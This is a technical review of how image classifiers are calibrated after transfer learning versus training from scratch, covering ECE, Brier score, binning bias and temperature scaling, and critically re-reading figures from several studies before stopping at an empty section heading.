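# Calibration of image classifiers after transfer learning and after training from scratch

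## What calibration means and how it is measured

An image classifier gives a picture a probability for each class on a fixed list, for example 0.92 for "cat", 0.05 for "fox" and small probabilities for the other classes. The classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A classifier that is right 70% of the time can be better calibrated than one that is right 95% of the time but gives every answer a probability of 99.9%.

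Many people who need an image classifier now adapt a network already trained on a large collection of images instead of training one from scratch. This often improves calibration, but the adapted network's confidence can still be well above or below its accuracy. The size of that gap depends a good deal on how it is measured.

### Confidence and what it should match

The last layer of the network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

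$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and that highest probability is the classifier's confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words: collect all the pictures on which the classifier has a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of those predictions should be right.

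This condition concerns only the predicted class, so researchers call it top-label calibration. A stricter version covers the whole list of probabilities. Among images that receive the same list, a class with probability 0.3 should be the true one 30% of the time. With hundreds of classes, almost no two images receive similar lists, so there are too few to average over, and most studies measure only top-label calibration. That gives no guarantee to a doctor who wants to know how likely the second diagnosis on the list is. Classwise calibration error partly addresses this by comparing probability with frequency for each class separately and then averaging over the classes.

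A classifier is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues) describes a medical setting where the difference matters. A hospital sends images with low-confidence predictions to a physician and accepts the other predictions. If it accepts every prediction with confidence above 0.95, it expects at most 5 errors per 100 accepted images. But if only 85% of those predictions are right, 15 in 100 are wrong, and no physician checks them. Underconfidence does less harm here, since it leads physicians to spend time on images that the classifier had right.

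### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

Researchers cannot check the definition directly, because confidence is continuous and a test set rarely contains two predictions with a confidence of exactly 0.8137. Instead, they usually sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and compute the accuracy and mean confidence in each bin.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin of predictions. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every bin lies on the diagonal. The model is overconfident in bins below the diagonal, where accuracy is lower than confidence, and underconfident in bins above it. *Calibration in Deep Learning*, a survey by Wang (2023), gives the opposite reading, which cannot be right with accuracy on the vertical axis. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from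 only a few images.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into a single number. With $n$ predictions sorted into $M$ bins,

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{M} n_m \, | a_m - c_m |,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ predictions with accuracy $a_m$ and mean confidence $c_m$. Take 100 predictions in two bins. The first bin holds 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, a gap of 0.10. The other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60, a gap of 0.05. Then

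$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08.$$

Papers write this as 0.08, 8% or 8. The number has no sign, so readers need the diagram, or at least the overall mean confidence and accuracy, to know the direction of the error. For example, if the 40 less confident predictions had an accuracy of 0.70 instead of 0.60, that bin would be underconfident by 0.05. The ECE would still be 0.08, but mean confidence over all 100 predictions would exceed accuracy by only 0.04.

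Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps weigh more. In the example it is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.10^2 + 0.4 \times 0.05^2} = \sqrt{0.007}$, or about 0.084. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) uses this measure and a version of ECE, and puts 100 predictions in every bin instead of using bins of equal width. Some papers also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

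The Brier score needs no bins. For each picture it adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, with $y_k = 1$ for the true class and 0 for the others, and then averages over the $n$ pictures:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

The Brier score runs from 0 for a classifier that is always certain and right to 2 for one that is always certain and wrong. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) sets out the classical result that the score splits into a squared calibration error and a refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after a perfect correction of the probabilities, because the classifier does not separate the classes well enough.

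The worked example shows the split if one scores only the confidence, against 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and assumes that every prediction's confidence equals its bin's mean. The Brier score is then 0.1795, of which 0.007 is the squared RMS calibration error computed above and 0.1725 is refinement. Nearly all of the score comes from the classifier being wrong a quarter of the time, and very little from its overconfidence. This is typical enough to matter when reading results, because a better Brier score may reflect only better accuracy.

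### Why a low ECE can mean little

ECE has the opposite weakness. If ten classes are equally common and a classifier gives each a probability of 0.1 for every image, its confidence is always 0.1 and it is right one time in ten. Its ECE is therefore zero, even though it cannot tell the classes apart. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on data augmentation, makes the same point in its appendix about random classifiers with nearly uniform probabilities. The Brier score of this classifier is 0.90, whereas a perfect classifier would score 0.

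Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, show that even a widely used model can get a low ECE with uninformative confidence values. They measured the accuracy of a pretrained vision transformer, fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, on 10,000 held-out images. They then replaced the model's confidence on each of 40,000 test images with that one accuracy figure. The predicted classes did not change, so accuracy stayed at 85.14%. With both scores multiplied by 100, the ECE fell from 9.42 to 0.18, below the 2.59 that the standard correction method reached, but the Brier score worsened from 22.73 to 27.51. The new confidence is the same for every image, so it cannot show which predictions are more likely to be correct. A paper that reported only accuracy and ECE, as many do, would have presented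 the change as an improvement. Chidambaram and Ge therefore ask for the Brier score or a similar loss next to every ECE figure, which seems a reasonable minimum.

#### Bins

The choice of bins affects ECE because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.8 to 1.0 and holds 50 predictions at 0.85, of which 95% are right, and 50 at 0.95, of which 85% are right. Both confidence values are off by 0.10, but the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so it contributes nothing to ECE. Splitting the bin at 0.9 leaves a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy in each half, and both gaps count toward ECE. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning lowers the measured calibration error.

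Narrower bins reduce this cancellation, but each bin then holds fewer predictions, so chance affects its accuracy more. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, a bin of 25 predictions at confidence 0.80 should contain 20 correct ones. Chance typically moves that count by about two in either direction, which creates a gap of 0.08 between accuracy and confidence. With 2,500 predictions in the bin, the typical gap is 0.008. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of offsetting each other.

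In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues used simulation to measure the bias in estimates of calibration error. They constructed a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidence values followed the pattern of a real network, drew 200 predictions from it, computed the squared version of the error with 15 equal-width bins, and repeated this a million times. The true error was zero, but the estimates were systematically large. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave estimates closer to the true error than equal-width bins did. The choice of bins also affects which correction method appears best. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), different error measures ranked the correction methods for one network more consistently with equal-count bins than with equal-width bins, with mean rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.37 respectively.

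The number of bins can distort comparisons of ECE between pretrained and from-scratch networks. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for a family of pretrained networks on 40,000 ImageNet images, varying the number of bins from 15 to 5,000. The more accurate networks appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. Bins with few images bias ECE upward, and this bias is larger for less accurate networks, so with enough bins it outweighs the real differences. A pretrained network is often more accurate than one trained from scratch, so on a small test set, which is common in medicine, part of its advantage in ECE may come from this bias alone.

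#### Better estimators

Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no estimator of squared ECE is accurate for every two-class problem. If a classifier's outputs cover some interval around a value $c$, then for any estimator there is some distribution of images and labels on which its average estimate is wrong by at least $c(1-c)/2$. At $c = 0.5$ this error is 0.125, and more test data does not reduce it, because accuracy could in principle change sharply between neighbouring confidence values and no finite sample can rule this out.

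Real classifiers are unlikely to behave so badly. If miscalibration does not fluctuate too much as confidence rises, it can be estimated well. Chatterjee and Barber sort the predictions by predicted probability and multiply each one's error by its neighbour's; if neighbours tend to be wrong in the same direction, the average product is positive. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a correction on part of the data and measure how much it reduces a suitable loss on the rest. On average, this gives a lower bound on the true calibration error. Neither method needs bins, but most published evidence on image classifiers predates both and uses plain binned ECE. Its figures are therefore best compared within a study, where the test set and the bins stay the same.

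### Temperature scaling

If a classifier's confidence is too high across the board, the obvious repair is to turn it down. Temperature scaling does this after training, without touching the network's weights. It divides all logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j / T}}$$

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities and lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises confidence. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At $T = 2$, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change.

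Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, among methods that apply a linear transformation to the logits, only temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. Matrix scaling can reorder the logits because it multiplies them by a fitted matrix and adds a constant for each class.

One finds $T$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p$ for the true class, on labelled images that the network did not train on. This is the same cross-entropy loss that training normally minimises. Because there is only one number to fit, this takes a fraction of a second and carries little risk of overfitting. However, if the network classifies every held-out image correctly, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fit pushes confidence towards 100%. A small held-out set can easily produce no mistakes by chance. Mattei and Loureiro suggest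 forbidding temperatures below 1 as a safeguard, though this also prevents correcting a classifier that really is underconfident.

A single temperature can correct only a classifier's average overconfidence or underconfidence, so it can't fix a classifier that is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. A temperature fitted on one kind of image also may not suit another.

### The overconfident networks of 2017

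A paper by Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling and made overconfidence a standard concern. A 2005 study had found that neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks, but Guo and colleagues found that the much more accurate networks of their own time were not well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet made more errors, but its ECE was 4.85%, compared with 16.53% for the ResNet, whose mean confidence was far above its accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.26%, while matrix scaling increased it to 25.49%, which is unsurprising because matrix scaling fits about 10,000 parameters to 5,000 held-out images.

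In Guo and colleagues' explanation, a large network that already classifies nearly every training picture correctly can still lower its training loss, but mainly by pushing its confidence on those pictures closer to 100%. It still makes mistakes on new pictures, and now makes them with high confidence. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log-likelihood on test images got worse. ECE grew with network depth and width, and it was higher for networks with batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) or little weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of these factors causes poor calibration.

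"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) mostly tested networks trained from scratch, but it also included two ResNets pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. Their expected calibration error (ECE) before correction was 9.19% for birds and 4.3% for cars, so even in 2017 pretraining did not guarantee good calibration. The paper's general conclusion that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated is now dated, since several later families combine high accuracy with good calibration.

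### Ways of training a classifier

Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the images of the target task. Pretraining comes before training on the target task and uses a larger and usually more general dataset, such as ImageNet. A model pretrained on a very broad dataset and meant for reuse on many tasks is called a foundation model. CLIP, the best-known example here, learned from images paired with text and can classify images without further training by comparing each one with the class names.

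Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained network on the target task. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change, usually in small steps and for a short time. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their from-scratch networks for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.1. They trained their pretrained networks for 100 epochs on a shrunken version of ImageNet, then for only 10 epochs on CIFAR at a learning rate of 0.001.

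A linear probe freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new final layer, which turns the network's internal description of a picture into logits. This takes little compute and preserves what the network has learned, but the network cannot adapt its description to unfamiliar images. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning falls between linear probing and full fine-tuning. LoRA, for example, freezes a large weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only the thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix and thin matrices of width 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Prompt tuning adds a few trainable vectors to the network's input and leaves all the original weights unchanged.

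The choice between these methods matters most for the vision transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts a picture into patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers of attention, which let every patch draw on information from every other. A convolutional network such as a ResNet instead slides small filters across the picture, so its design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn most of this from examples. A small dataset rarely contains enough of them, so a ViT trained on one from scratch tends to memorise the training pictures and do poorly on new ones. This is why ViTs usually start from pretrained weights. The poor performance also makes a fair comparison difficult, because when the from-scratch ViT is far less accurate, a difference in ECE or Brier score reflects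 the accuracy gap as well as any effect of pretraining on calibration.

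## Direct comparisons of pretrained and from-scratch classifiers

A controlled test of pretraining would train one architecture twice on the same images, once from random weights and once from pretrained weights, with the same number of epochs and learning rate. The two classifiers would also need similar accuracy, because otherwise a difference in Brier score would mostly reflect the difference in accuracy. Published comparisons tend to meet some of these conditions but not all. In most of them the pretrained classifier does better, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the pretrained weights and how much from the shorter training and higher accuracy that usually go with them.

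### Wide ResNets in 2019

In 2018 Kaiming He and colleagues argued that ImageNet pretraining mainly saves time, because a network trained from scratch for long enough reaches the same accuracy on standard benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues agreed about accuracy but suspected that calibration was a different matter. They trained 40-layer Wide ResNets (ResNets with extra channels in each layer) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 ImageNet classes shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. For Tiny ImageNet they removed those 200 classes from the pretraining data, so the network had not already learned to recognise them. The errors, in percent, were:

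| Dataset | ECE, from scratch | ECE, pretrained | RMS error, from scratch | RMS error, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.0 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

Pretraining at least halved both errors on every dataset, and it cut ECE on CIFAR-100 to a quarter. The choice of pretraining images made little difference. With Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the RMS error on CIFAR-10 was 3.1 instead of 2.9.

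These figures come without accuracies, which matters most for CIFAR-100. If the from-scratch network was overconfident at every confidence level, an ECE of 10.3% means its mean confidence was about 10 points above its accuracy. A pretrained network with the same mean confidence and 8 points more accuracy would have an ECE of about 2.5% solely because of its higher accuracy.

Other experiments in the same paper give mixed evidence on whether accuracy differed. In adversarial training, where a network learns from images altered to fool it, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images was 59.1% from scratch and 59.2% with pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues measured those networks' resistance to altered images but not their calibration. When they removed training images from some classes, pretraining lowered the CIFAR-100 error rate from 47.0% to 33.5% even at the mildest imbalance they tried. Similar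 accuracy on the full datasets is therefore a plausible assumption, but still an assumption.

### Ten epochs against a hundred

The from-scratch network also trained on the target images for 100 epochs, while the pretrained network was fine-tuned for 10 (20 for Tiny ImageNet) at a hundredth of the learning rate. Only the from-scratch network used dropout, which switches off a random 30% of the units in certain layers at each training step. Multiplying epochs by learning rate gives a crude estimate of how far the weights can move, and by that measure the from-scratch network's weights could move a thousand times as far as those of a network fine-tuned for 10 epochs.

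Dropout guards against overfitting, so it probably helped the from-scratch network's calibration, but the long training probably hurt it. According to Guo and colleagues, overconfidence develops late in training, once a network already classifies nearly all its training images correctly. The pretrained network's ten epochs at a low learning rate left little time for that.

A later paper on another subject gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, propose a new loss function. For comparison, they also trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-100 with ordinary cross-entropy and tracked them on validation images for 300 epochs. Two of these networks were VGG-16, an older convolutional design, and a 110-layer ResNet. The figures are percentages:

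| Epoch | VGG-16 accuracy | VGG-16 ECE | ResNet-110 accuracy | ResNet-110 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35.64 | 2.54 | 48.43 | 11.87 |
| 50 | 51.71 | 2.65 | 60.37 | 10.26 |
| 100 | 65.06 | 6.42 | 69.26 | 14.26 |
| 150 | 70.16 | 10.25 | 77.88 | 9.89 |
| 200 | 71.94 | 11.97 | 79.00 | 9.34 |
| 300 | 72.36 | 13.01 | 78.83 | 9.51 |

At epoch 50, the VGG-16 trained from scratch had an ECE close to that of the pretrained Wide ResNet of 2019. By epoch 300, its ECE was five times higher. Between epochs 150 and 300, its accuracy rose by only 2.2 points while its ECE rose by 2.8. Training length alone can therefore produce a gap in ECE as large as the one Hendrycks and colleagues found on CIFAR-100.

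The ResNet-110, by contrast, already had an ECE above 10% at epoch 25 and ended slightly lower, so stopping early would not have helped it. The 2019 networks were also ResNets, which weakens the case that training length explains the whole result. The early measurements are also snapshots from a long run, taken while the learning rate was still fairly high. A complete 50-epoch run that lowered the rate to near zero might give different results.

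Ten epochs of training are enough only for a pretrained network; the VGG-16 with the low ECE was wrong on almost half the pictures. Someone choosing between the two recipes as they stand can therefore take the 2019 result at face value. The confound with training length matters to someone who fine-tunes for much longer than 10 epochs, because the result doesn't show that calibration would stay the same. The length of pretraining seems to matter less. When Minderer and colleagues varied it and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, longer pretraining raised calibration error only slightly.

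#### Equal training length on medical images

Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification*, compared pretrained and from-scratch versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a 50-layer Wide ResNet. They trained every network for 300 epochs with the same optimiser, batch size and weight decay. The from-scratch networks had a learning rate of 0.001. For the networks pretrained on ImageNet, they trained only the new final layer for the first 30 epochs, and then the whole network at 0.0001. The learning rates differ tenfold, but 300 epochs is long enough for either kind of network to become overconfident.

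Sambyal and colleagues trained classifiers to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-step scale from photographs of the retina, and to detect tumour tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes. For both tasks, they drew training sets of 500 to 10,000 images and tested on 2,000.

On the retina photographs, the pretrained networks were far more accurate and generally had better Brier scores. Their ECE was lower than that of the from-scratch networks for some combinations of network and training-set size and higher for others. Taking all their measures together, Sambyal and colleagues judged the from-scratch networks marginally better calibrated.

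The Brier score reflects refinement as well as calibration, so if it improves and ECE does not, most of the improvement is probably in refinement. Here pretraining improved the networks' ability to distinguish the grades but did little to match their confidence to their accuracy. The low ECE of the from-scratch networks is weak evidence that they are good classifiers, since a network that has learned little more than how common each grade is can also have a low ECE.

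Their third dataset, 317 chest X-rays collected during the Covid-19 pandemic, showed no clear trend in calibration. A fifth of the images served as the test set, so only about 60 predictions were spread over the bins, and chance alone could hide a considerable difference.

These results fit the explanation that much of the benefit seen on CIFAR comes from short fine-tuning. However, retina photographs look very different from ImageNet pictures, and this difference may have removed the benefit instead. Repeating the 2019 experiment with 100 epochs of fine-tuning instead of 10 would help distinguish the two explanations.

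### Foundation models on eight tasks

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards, and they were pretrained on ImageNet or a smaller version of it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) make a much broader comparison that includes foundation models in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* On each of eight tasks, they trained six architectures from scratch (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, EfficientNet, MobileNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-Base) and fine-tuned four foundation models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE). On the four medical tasks, they also fine-tuned BiomedCLIP, which was pretrained on biomedical images and text. They used five loss functions for each model, which gave 420 classifiers in total, 240 trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned.

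Four tasks use everyday or wildlife pictures, for example recognising 182 categories in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The medical tasks cover breast density in mammograms, disease in chest X-rays, diabetic retinopathy, and tumours in tissue images. Many of the training sets are fairly large, such as the 35,126 retina photographs and the 272,192 tissue images, so data for training from scratch was not extremely scarce, as it was in the smaller medical experiments.

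Each task has an ordinary test set, from the same source as the training images, and at least one shifted test set. For example, the tissue classifiers were trained on images from three hospitals and then tested on images from two others that stain their samples differently. The object classifiers were trained on photographs and then tested on sketches, paintings and clip art of the same objects.

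Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch on both in-distribution and shifted test sets. The advantage was substantial under distribution shift, especially in Brier score but also in ECE. It also held when they averaged the predictions of three models.

The fine-tuned models were also more accurate, which affects ECE under shift. For example, two classifiers might be perfectly calibrated at the hospital where they were trained, one with 80% accuracy and mean confidence and the other with 90%. At a new hospital, the weaker one drops to 60% accuracy and 75% confidence, which leaves it 15 points overconfident. The stronger one drops to 85% accuracy and 88% confidence, a gap of 3 points. Its gap is smaller because its accuracy fell by only 5 points instead of 20, not because it is better at detecting unfamiliar images.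 Its confidence actually fell by less, 2 points compared with 5. Users still benefit from the smaller gap, but the lower ECE under shift may be largely a by-product of features that keep working on new images.

Training length is less of a worry here than in 2019. Roschewitz and colleagues kept the version of each from-scratch classifier with the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) on validation images, which avoided training far past the useful point. This does not remove the problem entirely, since the VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 was still gaining a little accuracy at epoch 300, long after its calibration had begun to deteriorate.

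#### Size or pretraining

The foundation models also differ in size from most of the from-scratch networks (a ViT-Base is much larger than a MobileNet), so comparing averages could mix the effect of pretraining with the effect of size. Roschewitz and colleagues sorted the from-scratch networks by size and found that calibration tended to get worse as the networks grew. Larger size, if it had any effect, would therefore have put the foundation models at a disadvantage.

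Roschewitz and colleagues also compared a ViT-Base trained from scratch with a ViT-Base that started from DINOv2 weights. The two models have the same architecture and size, but the pretrained one was better calibrated. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from pretraining and not from size, which seems right.

However, the control does not equalise accuracy, and a ViT trained from scratch is likely to be a weak baseline. The main comparison also includes this ViT in its from-scratch average, which may make training from scratch look worse than it is for someone who would sensibly choose a ResNet.

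### A vision transformer on CIFAR-100

How weak a from-scratch ViT can be is clear from the experiments of Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues. They trained one on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs with cross-entropy. They also fine-tuned a ViT-Base with earlier training on two versions of ImageNet, the larger with about 21,000 classes. They replaced its final layer and updated all weights for 50 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.00005 for the old layers and 0.0005 for the new one. The from-scratch networks in the study started at 0.1. Each figure below is the mean over five runs, in percent, with the standard deviation:

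| Correction | From scratch, accuracy | From scratch, ECE | Fine-tuned, accuracy | Fine-tuned, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 ± 4.8 | 16.4 ± 2.5 | 71.0 ± 19.2 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 48.4 ± 5.3 | 1.8 ± 0.7 | 74.5 ± 20.2 | 7.6 ± 0.5 |
| Vector scaling | 47.9 ± 5.3 | 1.7 ± 1.2 | 75.9 ± 18.2 | 2.0 ± 0.3 |

Without correction, the two classifiers' ECEs differ by a factor of eleven, the largest difference in any of these comparisons. But a practitioner would not want to use either classifier. The from-scratch ViT is wrong about half the time, as expected on a dataset too small for it.

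The fine-tuned ViT's accuracy averaged 71% over five runs with a standard deviation of 19 points, which means that fine-tuning went well in some runs and badly in others. Three runs at 85% and two at 50%, for example, would give this mean and standard deviation. Two other loss functions in the study brought the same network to about 92% with hardly any variation between runs, so the pretrained weights are not the cause. The 71% average may not describe any of the five classifiers, and it is a poor basis for estimating how much pretraining improved accuracy.

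The low ECE probably does not come only from the failed runs, although half-trained networks often have modest confidence, as the VGG-16 did at epoch 50. None of five numbers can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean, so no run had an ECE above about 2.3%. The spread in accuracy likewise implies that at least one run reached about 80%, so at least one fairly accurate fine-tuned ViT was also well calibrated. The ECE of a cross-entropy ViT that fine-tunes properly and reaches 92% accuracy remains unknown.

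#### A rival of similar accuracy

The from-scratch ResNet-110 in the same study is a better comparison because its test accuracy, 77.8%, was within the range of the fine-tuned ViT. Its ECE was 10.2%. The from-scratch VGG-16 reached 72.1% accuracy with an ECE of 13.2%. The fine-tuned ViT with 71.0% accuracy had an ECE of 1.5%. It was far better calibrated than either from-scratch model despite being less accurate than both, so higher accuracy cannot be the reason.

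This comparison comes closest to matching accuracy in these experiments, and it favours pretraining. However, the architectures differ, and so does the training length (300 epochs from scratch, 50 of fine-tuning). The accuracies are also close partly by accident, because the comparison depends on fine-tuning runs that went badly.

### After temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes almost no compute, so a network's ECE before scaling matters mainly to people who have no labelled images to spare for fitting the temperature. For everyone else, the relevant comparison is between the pretrained and from-scratch classifiers after scaling.

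Temperature scaling lowered ECE from 16.4% to 1.8% for the from-scratch ViT, from 10.2% to 2.9% for the from-scratch ResNet-110, and from 13.2% to 3.0% for the VGG-16. Nearly all of the ViT's miscalibration was therefore general overconfidence, which a single temperature parameter can correct.

The ECE of the fine-tuned ViT instead rose from 1.5% to 7.6%. The network with 48% accuracy now has the lower ECE, but there are good reasons not to conclude that it is better calibrated.

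The fine-tuned ViT's accuracy is 71.0% in the row without temperature scaling and 74.5% in the row with it. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so the two rows cannot describe the same trained networks on the same test images, and the difference in ECE may come partly from whatever else changed. Accuracy also differs between the from-scratch rows, at 49.0% and 48.4%, but that discrepancy is too small to explain a drop of almost 15 points in ECE.

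It is also odd that temperature scaling raised ECE. A temperature of 1 leaves a classifier unchanged, and the fitting procedure can return that value. If a classifier is already well calibrated, a temperature fitted on similar images should be close to 1 and have little effect. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to networks trained with their own loss function, and ECE rose in all seven combinations of dataset and network, usually by four points or more. Their explanation is that the method was designed for overconfident networks. But a temperature below 1 raises confidence, so the method should help underconfident networks too. The cause is more likely to be in the fitting. For example, the temperature may have had a lower limit, or the images used for fitting may have been easier or harder for the network to classify than the test images.

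The vector scaling result supports this suspicion. Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by its own factor and adds a constant; temperature scaling is the special case with equal factors and zero constants. The fine-tuned ViT had an ECE of 2.0% after vector scaling. If the more flexible method doesn't harm calibration, it is hard to see why temperature scaling would have to. The accuracies in the vector scaling row also differ, but vector scaling, unlike temperature scaling, can change predictions.

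With vector scaling applied to both models, the ECE is 1.7% for the from-scratch ViT and 2.0% for the fine-tuned one. This is no meaningful difference, so the fine-tuned model no longer has its elevenfold advantage in ECE. It is still more accurate (75.9% against 47.9%), which would show up in a Brier score. If a classifier will only be used on images like those it was trained on, and its makers can set aside some labelled images for recalibration, a lower ECE is therefore a weak reason to prefer pretraining, and better accuracy is a much stronger one.

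In the 2019 experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues held out a tenth of the Tiny ImageNet training images to fit a temperature, which reduced the pretrained network's RMS calibration error from 4.15% to 3.55%. This result does not show whether temperature scaling would have made the from-scratch network as well calibrated as the pretrained one, but the later results on CIFAR-100 suggest that it would have closed much of the gap.

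Pretraining's calibration advantage is more likely to remain after correction when the test data are shifted. In their main comparison, Roschewitz and colleagues applied a strong correction to the from-scratch classifiers. This correction sets a separate temperature for each image and uses the usual held-out images and a few texture photographs unrelated to the task. The fine-tuned foundation models were still better calibrated on the shifted test sets, whichever correction they received themselves.

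On the ordinary test sets, this baseline is less fair to training from scratch. Fitting a correction partly on unrelated images lowers a classifier's confidence, which helps when the images change but raised ECE in several of the tasks when they did not. For these test sets, it is fairer to compare the from-scratch classifiers with foundation models that received the same correction. On the shifted sets, the correction helped but did not close the gap. The held-out images come from the same hospitals or cameras as the training data, so a temperature fitted on them cannot account for how many more mistakes the classifier will make on images from elsewhere.

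## What pretraining data, training length and architecture contribute

A large vision transformer may differ from a ResNet-50 in architecture, size, pretraining data, training length and fine-tuning method. If the transformer has a lower ECE, any of these differences could be the reason. A few studies have varied one of these factors at a time, mostly with ImageNet as the target task.

### More images and longer pretraining

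In 2021 Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families, a family being one design and training method in several sizes. Most of these models are now dated, but the experiment on pretraining data remains useful. It used BiT ("Big Transfer"), a family of ResNets that Google pretrained on labelled images. The pretraining set was either ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, or JFT-300, a Google collection of about 300 million images. All the networks then went through fine-tuning on ImageNet and temperature scaling. R50x1 has 50 layers of ordinary width, and R101x3 has 101 layers with three times as many channels. Their ECEs, in percent, were:

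| Pretraining images | R50x1 | R101x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 1.85 | 2.72 |
| 12.8 million (ImageNet-21k) | 1.82 | 3.11 |
| 300 million (JFT-300) | 1.85 | 2.36 |

Pretraining the smaller network on more than 200 times as many images made no difference to its ECE. The larger network's ECE rose and then fell, with no clear trend. More pretraining data made the networks more accurate, especially the larger ones.

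The R50x1 figures are slightly less precise than they look. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with only 400 predictions in each, so part of each 1.85% is noise, which could mask a small real difference but is unlikely to mask a large one.

The networks in the table also differ in how long they pretrained, so the researchers ran further tests that varied either the number of images or the number of training steps. The number of images again had no significant effect on calibration. Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate and slightly worse calibrated. For R101x3, ten times as many steps lowered the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. Relative to the rise in ECE, this is a much larger gain in accuracy than the VGG-16 made in its last 150 epochs on CIFAR-100.

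Whether better calibration is worth a loss of accuracy depends on the cost of mistakes. Minderer and colleagues calculated this for a system that passes its least confident predictions to a person. Each image passed on has a fixed cost, and each mistake that the system lets through has a higher one. They compared two BiT networks, one with 8 points less error and the other with 0.9 points less ECE. The more accurate network had the lower total cost at every cost ratio they tried, as long as the system passed on no more than 70% of the images. A difference of about one point in ECE is therefore a poor reason to give up several points of accuracy.

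The kind of pretraining mattered more than the amount. SimCLR is a ResNet pretrained on unlabeled images, and ResNeXt-WSL is a related architecture pretrained on billions of social media hashtags. At a given accuracy, both tended to be worse calibrated than ResNets pretrained on conventional class labels.

### Is it the architecture?

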